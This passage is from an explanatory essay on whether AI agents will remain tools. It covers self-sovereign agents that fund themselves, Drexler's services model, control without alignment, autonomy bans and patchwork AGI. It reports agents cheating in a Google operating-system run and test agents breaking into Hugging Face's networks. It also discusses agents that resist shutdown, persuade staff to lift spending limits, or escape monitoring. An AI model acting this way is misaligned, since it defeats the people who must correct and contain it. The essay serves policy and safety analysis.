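Krier took the comparison with institutions from Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. In *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (2022), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Danzig argued that people had invented artificial intelligences long before computers. A market or a bureaucracy reduces the world to standard inputs, such as prices or ticked boxes. A market, for example, prices wheat and a Rembrandt by the same process. It then responds to patterns in those inputs without any model of what causes them, much as a person can notice that rain tends to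 follow a falling barometer without knowing why. Danzig thought the deep-learning systems of the time worked in the same way.

AI seems less strange when seen as the latest in a line of systems that includes markets and bureaucracies. Danzig noted that people once found both of these inhuman too, and mostly stopped complaining as they got used to them. But he didn't expect the adjustment to AI to be easy. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner described the birth of the market system as an agony that lasted from the thirteenth century well into the nineteenth, and Danzig expected AI to spread much faster.

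Danzig's paper offers only limited support for Krier's conclusion. Danzig wanted AI to be compared with institutions as well as with human minds. He counted the risk of losing control among the problems that AI shares with markets and bureaucracies. He also suggested controlling AI as organisations control junior officials, through probation, supervision and audits, which assumes that AI is something that acts. His sharpest contrast, that machines find correlations while only humans understand causes, dates from January 2022 and now looks out of date. Qu and colleagues mention agents that wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates code into computer instructions, with little human guidance. That would be hard to do without some working grasp of why code fails.

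The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls large models "cultural technologies", like writing, libraries and Wikipedia, which give people access to what others have learned. In the same passage, quoted on Willison's blog (2025), she rejects the idea that the models are individual agents like people. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) developed the idea of cultural technologies in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They wrote that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier job applicants and millions of other letter writers, with software in between.

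Farrell and colleagues call the summaries that such technologies produce *lossy*. These summaries are incomplete and selective, and nobody can recover the original from them. If the price of coffee rises by 10%, a café owner learns that she should buy less or charge more, but she can't tell from the price whether the cause was frost in Brazil or a new fashion in Seoul. Gross domestic product and election results are lossy too. Farrell and colleagues describe a large model as a lossy summary of its training data. As an example of the damage that such summaries can do, they cite central banks, which steered the financial economy by a few key variables and paid little attention to housing, where the instabilities behind the 2008 crisis were building up.

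People can also profit from what a summary leaves out. In *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi give an example from nineteenth-century Chicago, where the grain trade sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 5% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator could buy one lot with 3% dirt at the top price and an equal lot with 6% at the lower price, mix them to get 4.5%, and sell all of it as top grade. The owner would keep the profit because the grade hid the difference between 3% and 4.5%. Farmers felt cheated but struggled to explain how.

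Farrell and Shalizi describe a worse case, in which provincial statistics in Maoist China exaggerated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and over 30 million people starved. This supports Krier's point about incentives, since a system can do enormous harm that no one in it intended.

Lossiness is also a good reason to distrust what a chatbot writes about itself. If it writes that it is afraid of being switched off, it may only be repeating what machines say in many stories. But we can't use lossiness to determine whether something is an agent. Farrell and Shalizi apply the same concept to macaques, which keep a rough record of who would beat whom in a fight instead of remembering every encounter, and macaques certainly have aims.

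Farrell and Shalizi make the charge of category error more firmly than Krier does, and apply it to anyone who thinks of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". Yet their essay also criticises a 2025 paper by Krier, Justin Bullock and Samuel Hammond, which considered whether a single vast AGI system could do all of a bureaucracy's tasks. Farrell and Shalizi object that officials often have to choose between goals that have no common measure, as when the US War Production Board had to weigh the needs of the war against those of civilians. They argue that no optimising machine can find the correct answer to such political questions. So people who use the phrase "category error" about AI can disagree widely about what AI will be able to do.

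### What would count as a category error

In philosophy, a category error is a claim that can't be true of its subject because the subject is the wrong kind of thing. Gilbert Ryle's example from 1949 is a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. Another example is "The number seven is asleep", which no observation could count for or against.

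"This AI system will own itself" is a different sort of claim, because people could check whether the system pays for its own servers, whether anyone can stop it, and who decides what it works on. If the system fails these checks, the claim is false, or not true yet. Krier concedes this in his hedge, since something that is "not impossible" can't be a category error, and he wrote only that the usual talk "feels like" one. Farrell and colleagues also accept that an artificial system could in principle have the capacities of an intelligent agent, since human brains have them.

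Some common ways of talking about AI do make a category error. Anyone who looks over all the models, products and companies and then asks what "AI" wants is making much the same mistake as Ryle's visitor. Crediting a file of weights with wishes when nobody is running it is also a mistake. Farrell and colleagues write that language models are no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were, which seems right for the file. That doesn't make it true of an agent that someone builds by giving the model tools, a memory and a task. In March 2025 they thought AI was still very far from being able to act on a changing world, revise its picture of that world and devise new goals. Today's agents routinely act and revise their picture of the world within a task, but people disagree about whether they can devise new goals.

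Krier's opponents can also use the comparison with institutions. A charitable foundation has no owner, yet it holds money, hires staff and may outlive its founder by centuries. If AI resembles an institution, it isn't absurd to suppose that an AI system could hold assets and carry on without an owner. The important difference is that a foundation acts through trustees, whom a court can question or replace, while a self-sovereign agent would have none.

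Under current law, an AI system does not own itself. Courts look for a developer or operator to hold liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability lawsuit proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. But a person can legally own something without controlling it, as when their car is stolen.

### The opposite charge

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) accuse policymakers of the opposite mistake. They write that AI policy makes a "basic categorical error" by treating AI as an instrument and classifying it as some older kind of technology. The gorilla of their title stands for AI systems that have already become centres of power but that nobody mentions in policy meetings. They propose counting some advanced systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, the state and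 enterprises.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite as evidence that AI systems screen job applicants, decide on loans and carry out financial trades with little human involvement, and so have effects that once required an organised institution. They also cite as evidence that regulators treat AI inconsistently. The European Union's AI Act, for example, treats it partly as a product that must pass safety checks, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary that must disclose information. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think each analogy captures something about AI but misses the power it exercises.

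The loan example doesn't show that an AI system has power of its own. A bank chose the system, decides what it should optimise and can replace it. Danzig would describe this as a bureaucracy using a machine, and he predicted that the most urgent concerns about AI would be of this kind. The bank might find the system hard to give up once all its procedures depended on it, but it depends on electricity in the same way.

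Confusion about how to classify something doesn't show that it is an actor either. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues compare AI to Bitcoin, which US authorities treat as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for market regulation. UK courts and regulators, by their account, went back and forth before recognising crypto-assets as a new form of property, which didn't require calling Bitcoin an actor.

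Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call their claim "functional, not ontological". They argue that policy would work better if it treated some AI systems as actors, not that these systems are conscious or are persons. Theirs is a proposal about useful classification, as is much of what Krier wrote. Both sides also use similar comparisons. Krier likens AI to markets and bureaucracies and infers that it isn't a being, while Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues liken it to states and enterprises and infer that it is an actor. A system that no institution controlled would be a much better test of their disagreement than a bank's loan software.

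### An agent that pays its own way

Qu and colleagues try to define such a system. Their self-sovereign agent must cover its own costs, do its tasks without live supervision, be hard for any single party to shut down, and adjust when conditions change.

The definition doesn't mention consciousness or desire. Qu and colleagues assume that language models are not self-conscious and still follow instructions. Krier's objection to the idea of a separate species therefore doesn't apply to their claim.

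To fund itself, an agent needs an expected income that at least covers its running costs. Suppose an agent does 40 small online jobs a day at $3 each, and customers accept and pay for 70% of them. Its daily income in dollars is

$$40 \times 3 \times 0.7 = 84.$$

If the agent costs $100 a day to run, it loses $16 a day, and savings of $480 would last it 30 days. If it costs $60 a day, it gains $24 a day. To break even, customers would have to accept about 83% of its work at the higher cost, but only 50% at the lower one. If other agents offer to do the same jobs for $2, its income falls from $84 to $56 a day, and it could go out of business even at the lower cost.

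Running costs are falling too. The Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M2.5 model could run for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $24 a day. But Qu and colleagues note that other agent software uses a lot of computing, and that benchmarks rarely measure income and costs together. They cite a developer who reported that an agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Without knowing the costs, we can't tell whether the agent broke even.

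The other obstacles they listed in April 2026 concern agents' ability. They cite a success rate of only 2.5% for leading agents on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real freelance projects. That result is from 2025, and agents have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what they could earn now.

A more lasting problem is that small early mistakes can spoil all the later work that depends on them. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and the agent never catches its errors, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability could therefore turn an unprofitable agent into a profitable one. Qu and colleagues add that an agent which changes its own instructions or strategies may break things that used to work.

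Some critics expect cloud companies and governments to prevent self-sovereign agents. Qu and colleagues reply that central control would affect how common these agents are, but not whether they exist, and that even a few could matter, as early malware did. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that such agents are impossible, but planners mostly need to know how common they will be. A government might deal with five through ordinary police work, but would need a very different response to five million.

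The earliest self-sovereign agents may not be fully independent. Qu and colleagues think developers will probably start with arrangements that give them a share of the income. In one of these, the developer and the agents share a wallet, so the developer could restrain them by withdrawing the money. A court would then have someone to pursue, even if the developer no longer directed the agents.

### Whether such agents are inevitable

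Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks self-sovereign agents are certain to come. In "On the Loose" (2026), an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he distinguishes them from rogue agents such as those that got into Hugging Face's networks. A sovereign agent might do honest work for pay, and Ball wants the law to leave room for that. He expects at least some agents to be both sovereign and rogue.

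Ball compares their arrival to that of a new species in an ecosystem, the kind of image Krier objected to. But Ball's argument rests partly on instrumental convergence and doesn't depend on biology or consciousness. He adds that some of the abilities an agent would need to sustain itself also make it useful to businesses, so companies will develop them anyway. This qualifies Krier's argument from demand, because customers who pay for an agent that can run for weeks unaided are also funding much of what it would need to operate without customers.

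Ball's other reason is that people he has met, some with considerable resources, have told him they intend to release such agents. Some thought of it as performance art, and others were convinced that mere computation could never be unsafe. This is a strong reason to expect at least one attempt, since it takes only one determined person, but a much weaker reason to call the outcome inevitable. A released agent will soon stop if it can't pay its bills, or if companies remove its copies faster than it makes them. Ball gives no date beyond "sooner or later" and "probably soon", so it is hard to say what would count against his forecast.

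Ball also reads more into the term "self-sovereign" than Qu and colleagues do. They use it to mean operational independence, which is an agent's ability to do its tasks without live oversight. Ball's essay describes self-sovereignty as an agent's ability to decide what it wants to do. An agent could work without live oversight and still lack that ability, and only that ability would give it ends of its own.

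Ball apologises in the essay for not having written about the subject seriously enough before, but he doesn't present it as a change of mind. He explains that he and many colleagues discussed the subject candidly in private but used tamer language in public, partly because people would have called them doomers. In March 2025, in a passage that Farrell and Shalizi quote, he described executives whose thousands or millions of agents obey an order in unison. That description is compatible with the later essay, since obedient company agents could exist alongside agents that nobody owns.

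*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a digital wallet doesn't make an AI agent autonomous. Some cryptocurrency projects suggest that it does, because an agent with a wallet can earn, spend and "survive". The paper treats an agent's ability to act on what it perceives and learns as separate from its ability to keep running when someone tries to stop it. A wallet provides neither. It automates payments so that a human doesn't have to approve each one, which conventional financial systems can also do. The paper still includes unstoppable autonomous agents among the threats that researchers should study.

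Ball doesn't know how many self-sovereign agents there will be. He says running costs are the only limit built into the technology, and he suspects that competition will push the pay for online piecework down to what an agent needs to keep running. Krier's argument from demand and cost is more useful on this question than the charge of a category error. An agent without an owner would have to compete with agents whose owners have bank accounts, bulk discounts on computing, and a legal address where customers can sue them, and most customers would probably prefer the agents with owners. Crime is an exception, because an agent that steals doesn't need anyone to choose it over a cheaper rival, and Ball expects many self-sovereign agents to commit or assist crimes.

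## The case that capable agents can remain tools

People who expect capable agents to remain tools argue that ability and independence are separate. On their view, a system can plan and act for weeks while someone else sets its goal, limits what it may use and can stop it. This is their reply to the concern that an agent may become harder for its owner to direct as it needs less help.

A Google project from May 2026 illustrates how capable agents can remain tools. Google reported that a few dozen agents had together built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 in fees. Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues examined the claim in a newsletter named after the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long. The agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, so the team added safeguards against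 cheating and ran the task again. The software could also kill and restart agents that got stuck. The agents did a great deal by themselves, but people had spelled out what they wanted, changed the conditions when they disliked a result, and kept the means to stop any agent. It is unclear what else people did, because Google never defined what it counted as human intervention.

### General ability without a general agent

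*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) is the most developed version of this view, which Drexler calls comprehensive AI services. He wrote the report between 2016 and 2018, when most work on superintelligence assumed that a very advanced AI would be something like a mind with goals. He proposed looking instead at what AI systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks.

His standard example is translation. Text goes in, text comes out, and the job is over. A translator improves as it learns more psychology, history and chemistry, so the best one might know more about the world than any person does. But if developers grade it on cost as well as quality, training pushes it to apply all that knowledge to the page in front of it and nothing else. One way to write such a grade is

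$$S = Q - \lambda R,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the translation, $R$ is the computing it uses and $\lambda$ is the price put on computing. If another minute of work would add 0.2 points of quality and cost 0.5, the translator scores best by stopping. The agent that endlessly rechecked its 32 paperclips had no such price to pay. Drexler concludes that strong optimisation for a bounded task works as a constraint on a system, whereas people usually fear that it will make the system more dangerous.

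Drexler also thinks time limits matter, because instrumental convergence mostly affects goals that extend into the indefinite future. A system whose only goal is to translate one page gains nothing by continuing to run after it delivers the page. He supports this with Bostrom's own "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If that is true, a superhumanly intelligent system can have a small goal with a fixed end date.

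Drexler argues that many narrow services can add up to general intelligence because one of the services is developing new services. When a customer wants something that no existing system does, some systems interpret the request and ask the customer to clarify it, others suggest designs, and others build and test the new service, monitor it in use and upgrade it. Together they can produce a competent system for any task, although none of them is competent at every task.

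Drexler argued that AI will automate and accelerate AI research, because advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, and AI research consists of human tasks. The parts of that work, such as designing chips, devising benchmarks and searching for better network architectures, are only loosely connected, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. AI progress could speed up further progress, even explosively, without any system rewriting its own code. Drexler thought people could let basic research run fast with little supervision. Applications need much more human guidance, but he saw that as part of the job, since developers have to find out what customers want anyway.

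Drexler expected people to want AI systems that plan and act, and he thought an advanced AI industry could build even a general agent as one product among others. But such an agent would arrive in a world that already had equally capable services for advice and security, and it would offer customers little that those services didn't.

This model would split the job of the agent that has to keep a company's travel costs low for ten years among separate services. One would forecast fares, another would book a given trip within a given budget, and a third would audit the month's spending. Each would finish its task within hours, and the finance director would remain responsible for the ten-year goal.

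Drexler expected organisations that use AI services to keep pursuing resources and their own survival. The long-term goal then belongs to the organisation instead of the AI, but it could move back. If the finance director hands the co-ordination to a system that keeps notes from month to month, a machine again has a long-term task. Drexler acknowledged part of this problem and called for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

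In 2023, Drexler said that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but that language models, a single general technology, were now translating, writing code and answering medical questions. He thought this still fitted his account, because a prompt or extra training can confine a general model to a narrow role. But the generality of language models weakened his argument that a general agent would be more complicated to build than a set of services. He also noted that a model trained on human writing can play an AI that seeks conquest if someone prompts it to, regardless of what a rational agent would do.

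By then he favoured an "open agency", in which some models propose plans, others look for flaws, and people decide which plans to pursue. He still knew of no good argument that a powerful unitary agent would be more valuable, but he now thought that people would probably build one anyway. His model was partly a forecast in 2019 that people would have little reason to build general agents, but since 2023 it has mainly been an argument that they don't need to.

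### Tool AI and its critics

The dispute over whether anyone needs agents is older than Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute had overlooked what he called tool AI. Google Maps, for example, works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a far more powerful system could work the same way. It would calculate which action best served some purpose, then describe that action, its likely results and the alternatives. An agent would go on to carry out the action.

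Yudkowsky answered a few weeks later, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, that leaving out the last step does not make a planner safe. Drivers know what a good route is and can recognize one on a map, but a system planning how to cure a disease would search through far more plans than anyone could read, each with more consequences than anyone could list. The system would have to choose which plans to show and which side effects to mention, and it would need a good understanding of what people care about to choose well. Having a person approve the plan would cause a delay but add very little safety if that person couldn't assess it.

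Drexler suggests a partial remedy: developers could reward an adviser only for accurately predicting what would happen if the client chose each option. An adviser rewarded whenever its client ends up better off gains by talking the client into its favourite plan, and this change removes that incentive. Several advisers could also compete to find faults in one another's proposals. These measures address manipulation better than they address the large number of side effects, and Drexler warns that competition might still favour advisers with appealing messages.

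Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) makes a different objection, that tools will lose to agents even if tools are safer. Part of the argument is economic, since human approval is slow and expensive. A booking with 30 one-minute steps takes half an hour without approvals, but three hours if a person spends five minutes approving each step. The other part is that a system that can choose what data to study, which experiment to run, how long to think and which outside program to call will learn more than one that waits for whatever people give it. Agents would therefore become better than tools even at giving advice.

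Gwern's forecast has held up well. Developers now train their leading models on long series of actions, and their customers buy agents. But Gwern uses "agent" to mean a system that acts, and the argument doesn't imply that such a system has any goal its owner didn't choose. In the booking example, the task would take 35 minutes in total if the customer approved only the payment. Few customers would want to give the other 29 approvals, but many would probably want to give that one. Competition clearly removes a lot of supervision, but an agent can still have an owner who chooses its goals.

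Drexler made a similar distinction between tactics and strategy. In markets and on battlefields, speed is a strong reason to let machines make tactical decisions. People have more reason to keep making strategic decisions themselves, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less, people can evaluate the advice they get, and senior leaders like to keep their authority. For example, a trading firm may let software make split-second decisions about when to sell a share, while the partners decide whether to trade in bonds at all.

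The boundary could shift, however. If rival firms use AI to revise their strategy every afternoon, partners who meet once a quarter will look slow. And partners who always accept the software's advice because it has usually been right keep little more than the formal power to refuse it. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is already pushing AI into use faster than people can control it.

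### Control without approving every step

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept the critics' point about approvals. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that anyone who has to review every action will usually either start approving actions without scrutiny or lose to a less careful rival. Developers could instead rely entirely on alignment, training a model to act as they intend and then leaving safety decisions to it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the most useful methods lie between these extremes.

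Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on separating capability from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They want to keep capable systems from becoming powerful. They oppose the view that AI systems will gain power as they become more capable, and that this will lead to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to think that nobody can stop a capable system from gaining power, so they try to make sure that a powerful system will be benign.

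The travel agent might have a payment card with an $800 limit and no access to payroll files, following what security engineers call the principle of least privilege. A circuit breaker could halt the agent if it made ten bookings in a minute. The agent could reserve refundable fares, so that someone could undo a mistake the next morning, and refer unusual requests to a person. A simpler and more reliable program could check its work. These limits hold however clever the agent is, unless it finds a way around them or persuades someone to lift them.

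That exception matters because an agent with superhuman powers of persuasion could talk the finance department into raising the $800 limit. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and it treats control as much easier if that is right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expected market forces to favour control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be worth buying. Their best evidence is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and did well, while Cruise and Uber were less careful and closed or sold their self-driving businesses. Regulators helped, since they could revoke a company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Its harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so companies had less reason to prevent them. By that logic,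 customers will punish an AI travel agent that books the wrong week but may never notice one that steers them towards slightly more expensive hotels.

Narayanan and Kapoor went further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), writing that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster change, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputing that control without alignment is enough.

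Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised their view of how hard it is to control agents, after agents that AI companies were testing broke into outside systems. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now say that control of agents "is not a solved problem". They still expect extra spending on control to achieve more than extra spending on alignment, and they argue that known methods would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

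The revision weakens the argument from market forces more than the distinction between capability and power. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to contain its agents and knew of methods that would have worked, yet it did not use them. But the agents could do harm because they had reached the internet, the sort of access Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to restrict. Both writers are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up if companies and governments invest enough in it.

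A second proviso is that *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. Drexler's account of automated research suggests that such a discontinuity wouldn't require an agent that improves itself. Research could accelerate sharply while every system involved remained a service, leaving the people who design limits for agents much less time to test those limits.

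### Proposals to forbid full autonomy

If competition and carelessness both erode control, AI will stay a tool only if people insist on it. *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that they should. Aguirre takes "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence and sees the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car has autonomy without much generality, and a chess program excels at only one thing. Aguirre wants companies to build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three properties.

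To enforce this, he proposes legal caps on the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems, and strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, which means a company would pay for the harm its system does even if nobody was negligent. These rules would counter Gwern's economic argument, because a company could no longer undercut its rivals by removing the human if the law barred all of them from doing so or made them all liable for the resulting harm.

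The caps would be hard to maintain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also by Kapoor and Narayanan, does not discuss Aguirre, but its case against restricting access to advanced AI applies to his caps. Nuclear controls work fairly well because bombs need enriched uranium, but the essay argues that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. A single breakthrough that made models cheaper to train could defeat controls that rely on high training costs. Aguirre's liability proposal is less vulnerable because it would apply however little computing a dangerous system needed.

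*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks AI systems by how much control people hand over to them. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses between paths a programmer laid down, calls outside tools, and decides for itself whether to take another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code without constraints. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that the risks to people increase with each level and that developers should not build systems at the highest one.

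What this proposal would ban depends on the meaning of "constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run new code, so a ban on that alone would cover some of the most widely used AI products. A ban only on writing and running code outside limits set by people would allow those products, but somebody would still have to set limits that work, which is the engineering problem Kapoor and Narayanan describe.

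Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, think that AI could develop in several directions and that too much research goes into one of them, full automation, though they don't call for a ban. They blame this partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. If they are right, some of the pull towards autonomy comes from what researchers find interesting, and funders could change that without working against market incentives.

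### What people already delegate

By late 2026 consumers were giving agents a good deal of freedom. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). On 2 December 2026 OpenAI opened its own personal agents, Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things on their own initiative, through the accounts a user connects (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

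People plainly want more than Karnofsky's kind of tool, which recommends an action and leaves the rest to the user. But the number of accounts doesn't measure how much they delegate, and someone who lets an agent sort their email may never let it spend money. Users of Dots also choose which accounts to connect, so in principle they decide what their agent can access.

An agent that acts on its own initiative still does not fit the definition of a tool easily. If someone asks an agent to help them stay in touch with their family, and perhaps months later it sends their aunt flowers, the user chose only the broad aim, and the agent chose the flowers, the date and the price.

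### Four tests for a deployed agent

To tell whether such an agent is still a tool, we need to know who sets its goal, who can stop it, who is responsible for what it does, and whether the responsible person can follow what it is doing. We can test all four, but we can't settle any of them from the product's description.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the setting and getting of goals, so a person who instructs an agent controls it only if its work brings about what they asked for. A good test is to change the goal halfway through a long task. If a finance director tells an AI agent booking travel to stop minimising costs and start minimising travel time, its next bookings should change, and so should the work of any other agents it has already delegated work to. A sub-goal such as keeping a login active is harmless if the agent drops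 it when the task ends. If the agent keeps the login active after the director has cancelled the task, it has begun to act for something other than the director's goal.

The only convincing evidence that an owner can stop an agent is a drill, which the owner should hold without warning and while the agent is busy. The drill has to cover the agent's copies, scheduled jobs and rented servers as well as the window on the screen. The shutdown also has to be fast. If an agent makes 50 purchases a minute and its owner needs ten minutes to notice a fault and shut it down, 500 purchases will go through first. An owner who can't react faster needs an automatic circuit breaker or a slower agent.

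Another test of whether an agent remains a tool is whether someone answers for what it does. When an agent buys the wrong thing, the user can blame the developer, the developer can blame the user's instructions, and the shop can refuse a refund. The agent passes this test if a contract or law settles in advance who pays, and that party has the money. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. That would cover an agent being tested in a laboratory, where there is no customer to share the blame. It is less clear how much a company should pay when a customer gave a reckless instruction.

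*Whether that person can follow what it does.* Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* places many failures in the gap between what users authorise and what agents produce. Users say what they want in ordinary language, while the software grants permission one operation at a time. Suppose the director asks the travel agent, which has permission to delete records, to clear out old bookings. Each deletion is allowed, but together they could wipe out receipts the company needs for its taxes. A confirmation box for each deletion wouldn't help, because no single deletion looks wrong.

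To test this, someone could pause the agent before an important step and ask the person responsible what the agent is about to do and why. That person doesn't need to read the whole log to answer, but does need a reliable summary, and for a task that lasts weeks another AI will probably write it. Yudkowsky's objection to tool AI then applies to the summary, because the second AI has to judge which details the person would care about. The owner can check a random sample of the agent's actions against the log, or have rival companies' models summarise the same work and compare the results. An owner who does neither may not know when to switch the agent off, even if they set its goal, control the off switch and pay for the damage.

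## The case that general intelligence may arise among many interacting agents

Some people who expect an ecosystem rather than a single agent still worry that a network of agents could become generally intelligent without anyone deciding to build a general intelligence, and perhaps without anyone noticing. They point out that an owner can set an agent's goal, stop it at will, pay for its mistakes and follow its work, and still not know what it is contributing to once it deals with thousands of agents that belong to other people.

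Krier is one of them, and the main statement of this view is *Distributional AGI Safety*, a paper on patchwork AGI that he wrote with Tomašev and three other colleagues at Google DeepMind. In a patchwork, the agents could together do whatever people can do, although each alone would fall well short of that. The paper's criticism of most safety methods is that they assume a single system whose developer can test and fix it before release, while a patchwork that forms by itself has no such developer.

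### A report that four agents write together

Their example is a financial analysis. Agent A takes the request, divides up the work, and sends agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, works out trends from the figures and the news. Agent A then writes the summary. None of the four agents could have produced the analysis alone.

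However, the main thing each agent lacks is a tool. One good agent with a search engine, a document reader and somewhere to run code could probably write the report by itself. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report on superintelligence, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede that specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial. The members tend to be generalist models with different instructions, and the gains often come from working in parallel.

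The hypothesis is more convincing where nobody would give one agent access to all the information a task requires. A bank won't give a tax adviser's agent access to its customers' accounts, and a hospital won't share its records with the bank or the adviser. But three agents that each had access to one set of records could answer one another's questions, and together do work that no single agent, however capable, had permission to do alone.

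Tomašev and colleagues give two other reasons to expect agents with complementary skills. First, a scaffold that makes an agent good at reviewing contracts may make it worse at other things. Second, the best general model costs too much for most jobs, as Krier has also argued. Both reasons would weaken if general models became cheap and good at nearly everything.

A patchwork could also include people. If a network of agents paid a surveyor to photograph a roof and a chemist to check a result, but chose its own goals, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense.

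### Protocols, orchestrators and the cost of joining

Agents can't pool their skills unless they can find and understand one another. Tomašev and colleagues point to two shared standards, Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Google's Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. If every pair of agents needed its own custom connection, $n$ agents would need

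$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

connections, or 4,950 for a hundred agents. With a common standard, a developer connects each agent once, so a hundred connections are enough. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

An *orchestrator* decides which agent does what, as agent A does in the example. A better orchestrator could make a network suddenly more capable by dividing tasks more sensibly among the same agents. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) describes this jump mathematically as a transition, like water freezing. In its model, an operator can trigger the transition just by improving how agents route work and how clearly they communicate, so tests of individual agents wouldn't detect the change. Agents below a certain ability can't make the transition in this model, even with strong orchestration.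 The model shows how a jump could happen, but it isn't evidence that any real network is close to one.

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork of agents doesn't necessarily need an orchestrator. The agents might instead find one another through directories and buy the skills they lack.

How soon this could happen depends partly on the cost of adopting agents. When firms took up electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and productivity dipped before it rose. If connecting agents to a firm's systems stays expensive, networks will remain sparse and general capability will take longer to emerge. If standards cut the cost to almost nothing, Tomašev and colleagues fear "hyper-adoption", in which the network grows faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. What companies pay for software integration is therefore a useful warning sign.

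### Why there may be no moment of arrival

A company that trains a single model can test it on a particular day and announce the result. For a network, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest measuring how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability, and watching for changes in which agents interact. If a few agents start exchanging a great deal of information and keep doing so, they may be forming what Tomašev and colleagues call an "intelligence core".

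None of these signs shows exactly when a group of agents becomes generally intelligent. Companies have always solved problems that no employee could solve alone, so the breadth of the problems a group can solve matters, and that can grow gradually. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend tracking trends as well as setting thresholds.

Choosing which group to test is also hard. Fifty agents can form 230,300 different teams of four, and agents may be copied, deleted or replaced between tests. If they come from rival companies, there may be nobody who can test them together. Researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, wrote in 2025 that no framework required or enabled AI laboratories to evaluate how their agents interact with those of other laboratories.

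### When many agents count as one

An agent needs a goal, some understanding of its situation, the ability to plan and the means to act, but these can come from separate places. An AI agent therefore need not be *unitary*, or practically indivisible as a person is, although people usually picture it that way. An executor carrying out a will, for example, makes plans to achieve the goals of someone who has died. A company's AI travel agent might take its goal from a customer's written request, its knowledge from an airline's seat data, its plan from a model and its means from a payment service. None of these is a travel agent by itself, and the company could quickly replace any of them.

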